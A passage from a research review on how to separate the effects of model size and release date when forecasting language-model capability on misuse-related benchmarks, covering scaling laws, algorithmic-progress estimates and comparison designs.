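Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject a single long trend because, they argue, every benchmark belongs to a particular era and stops being useful once models master it. They instead compare open and closed models within each of three eras. This is a reasonable way to measure the lag between them, but it can't measure the effect of date on capability from one era to the next.

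### Which models to count

Ordinary regression treats each model as independent evidence, but fine-tuned copies of one base model share most of what determines their scores. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 leaderboard entries came from only 211 base models. If copies of the same base always scored the same, the 770 entries would hold no more information than 211, and the calculated margins of error would be too narrow by a factor of √(770/211), or about 1.9. Mertens and colleagues calculated margins that allow for similarities between models from the same developer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used at most three models from any one paper.

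Choosing only record-holders creates a different problem, because the best of many models can improve even if the typical model doesn't. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten models will score about 65 on average, and the best of a hundred about 75. If developers release ten models one year and a hundred the next, the record will probably rise by about ten points even if training methods don't improve.

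Record-holders also tend to be large, so size and date are especially hard to separate among them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fitted forecasts to earlier models and checked them against later ones, using 38 models and six general benchmarks. Across all the models, forecasts from release date missed by about 15 points and forecasts from training compute by about 10. For record-holders alone, date did better. Forecasts that first predicted a general capability score and then the benchmark result missed by about 8 points when based on date and by 10 or 11 when based on compute. This makes sense because the best models use more compute and better training methods over time, while weak models can be released at any time.

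The explanation for progress also depends on which models an analyst picks. Mertens and colleagues found that extra compute could account for the entire gain from the best model of their first period (Llama 2 70B) to the best of their last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). But the compute required for the smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, as better training methods, some shared across the field and some specific to one developer, made up for the reduction. Both trends matter for misuse because the first affects how dangerous the most dangerous available model is, while the second affects how many people can run a moderately capable one.

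### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size or compute. Researchers usually derive one by training a series of models, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead derives scaling laws from 77 published base models from 21 families.

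They first looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain scores on eight or so common benchmarks. One general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. They then assumed that each family f turns compute into ability at its own rate:

ability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

The line explained over 90% of the variation in general ability within each model family. A second formula used a logit to relate ability to performance on harder tasks. Fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two agent benchmarks, and programming skill contributed heavily to the prediction.

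The method allows comparison between different families, but it has no term for date. Any progress over time appears as a difference in θ and ν between older and newer families. Pimpale and colleagues point out that forecasts based on one family's compute would therefore underestimate future models.

Later work also examined time and found that its effect depends on the skill. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked how many models from the next exceeded it. If training methods had improved a great deal, far more than 2% would have exceeded it.

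On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of newer models above the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In hard mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often, so date mattered even at equal compute. The check isn't very strict, because the share could nearly double and still count as stable. But another result supports the distinction between MMLU-Pro and mathematics. Base models already scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but well below them in mathematics.

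*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds separate patterns for different skills instead of one general law. If hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern as MMLU-Pro and hacking follows the same pattern as mathematics, then at equal compute, a later release date should raise WMDP scores only a little but hacking scores considerably.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

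Epoch AI addresses the same problem by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. It calls this reduction algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes.

Its 2024 study used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted ordinary text. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law for loss, the error in those predictions, and let both parameters (P) and training tokens (D) become more effective over time:

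loss = A / (P × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. In the team's preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (plausible range 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The team warned that the contributions of larger models and better methods were hard to separate because the two had arrived together.

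#### Developers choose the size

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that every regression of this kind is open to bias because developers know how good their methods are before they decide how large a model to train. A developer with excellent data might release a 30-billion-parameter model when a weaker rival needs 300 billion parameters to match it. The regression would then underestimate the effect of size and overestimate the effect of date.

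Whitfill's evidence is a gap between two estimates of the exponent β, which describes how much a model improves with more data. Experiments that keep the training method fixed give about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so the rate could be nine times too high. If so, a halving time of eight months would become about six years. Whitfill presents this as preliminary, because the two estimates could differ for other reasons, and the bias would run the other way if the developers with the best methods also used the most data.

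A developer term removes only part of this bias, because a developer's methods can improve from one model to the next. Whitfill recommends running experiments or finding something that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

#### Borrowing the size effect from model families

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues separates the effects of size and date in two steps, much as the worked example does. It first estimates the effect of compute within three Llama families, each with four models that share a training method. It then applies that estimate to the best models of each date and attributes the remaining improvement to progress over time.

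On the study's capability scale, tenfold more compute added about 0.39 points, and a year of progress at fixed compute added about 0.30. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

10^(0.30 / 0.39) ≈ 6

per year. But the three families gave very different answers, with central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. A modest error in the size effect becomes a large error in the date effect, because the first is in the denominator of an exponent.

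#### Size and date may not simply add up

Size and date are also hard to separate because new methods may help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained some small models with the transformer, the design that language models use today, and others with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Later refinements to the transformer gave a modest gain, about the same at every scale.

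If this pattern is general, the regression needs another term, size multiplied by date. Without it, an analyst could see large new models improve and wrongly expect small new models to improve as much. Mertens and colleagues tried such a term, and their estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, so applying their result to commercial models means extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested.

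#### How far the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the available estimates of how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. Their ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times less. The author's best guess is 10 times less, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Part of the disagreement comes from where each calculation starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each capability level, and estimates progress at 16× to 60× per year. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where it was also posted, replied that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for what they could do. Later models could easily look efficient by comparison.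 However, a large model's inefficiency still matters when estimating how soon a smaller model will match it.

### What has been done for misuse tests

Nobody seems to have published a regression of hacking, biology or chemistry scores on both size and date. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles, from release date alone. In early 2025 they predicted that the best models would score 55% to 66% by January 2026, depending on how much effort testers put into eliciting the models' capabilities. Ren and colleagues related WMDP scores to training compute but not to release date.

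The University of Alicante's hacking study comes closest to having the right data, but it doesn't include a 4B or 9B model from a newer generation. Such a model would be the equivalent of the 8B model from 2026 that determined the answer in the worked example.

### Comparing three designs

A tester can choose a few models that differ in only one respect, instead of adjusting for differences between hundreds of models. Three designs work this way, and each answers a different question.

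| Design | Example | What stays the same | What the difference in scores measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-release size sweep | The Llama-3 models on WMDP | Developer, approximate date and, ideally, training method | Size, with parameters and compute combined |
| Same-size successors | Qwen 27B, from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 | Developer and parameter count | Everything the developer changed between releases |
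| Same-base upgrade | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Developer, parameter count and pretraining | Additional post-training |

Of the three designs, only the size sweep measures the effect of size, and it can't measure the effect of date. Same-size successors measure what most people mean by the effect of release date, but they can't show whether it came from new data, more compute or better post-training. A same-base upgrade isolates the effect of post-training. It is also the most relevant design for judging how dangerous an old model could become, because other people can post-train a base whose weights are public. In either comparison over time, giving both models the same practice on similar tasks before the test would show how much of the newer model's lead comes from familiarity with the test.

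Combining a sweep with successors gives a grid of two sizes at two dates. The grid can also show whether newer methods help large models more:

(large new − small new) − (large old − small old)

In the worked example, an 800B model from 2024 would have scored 64. The result is therefore (84 − 60) − (64 − 40) = 0, which means the effects of size and date are additive. A positive result would mean that the larger size had gained more.

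The main obstacle in hacking is the small number of tasks. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 questions, so for models that score around 75%, the margin of error is about three points for the difference between two models and about five points for the grid calculation. On a pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks and scores near 50%, these margins are about 22 and 31 points, both larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in size on WMDP. Repeating the grid with models from ten developers would reduce the 31-point margin to about 10.
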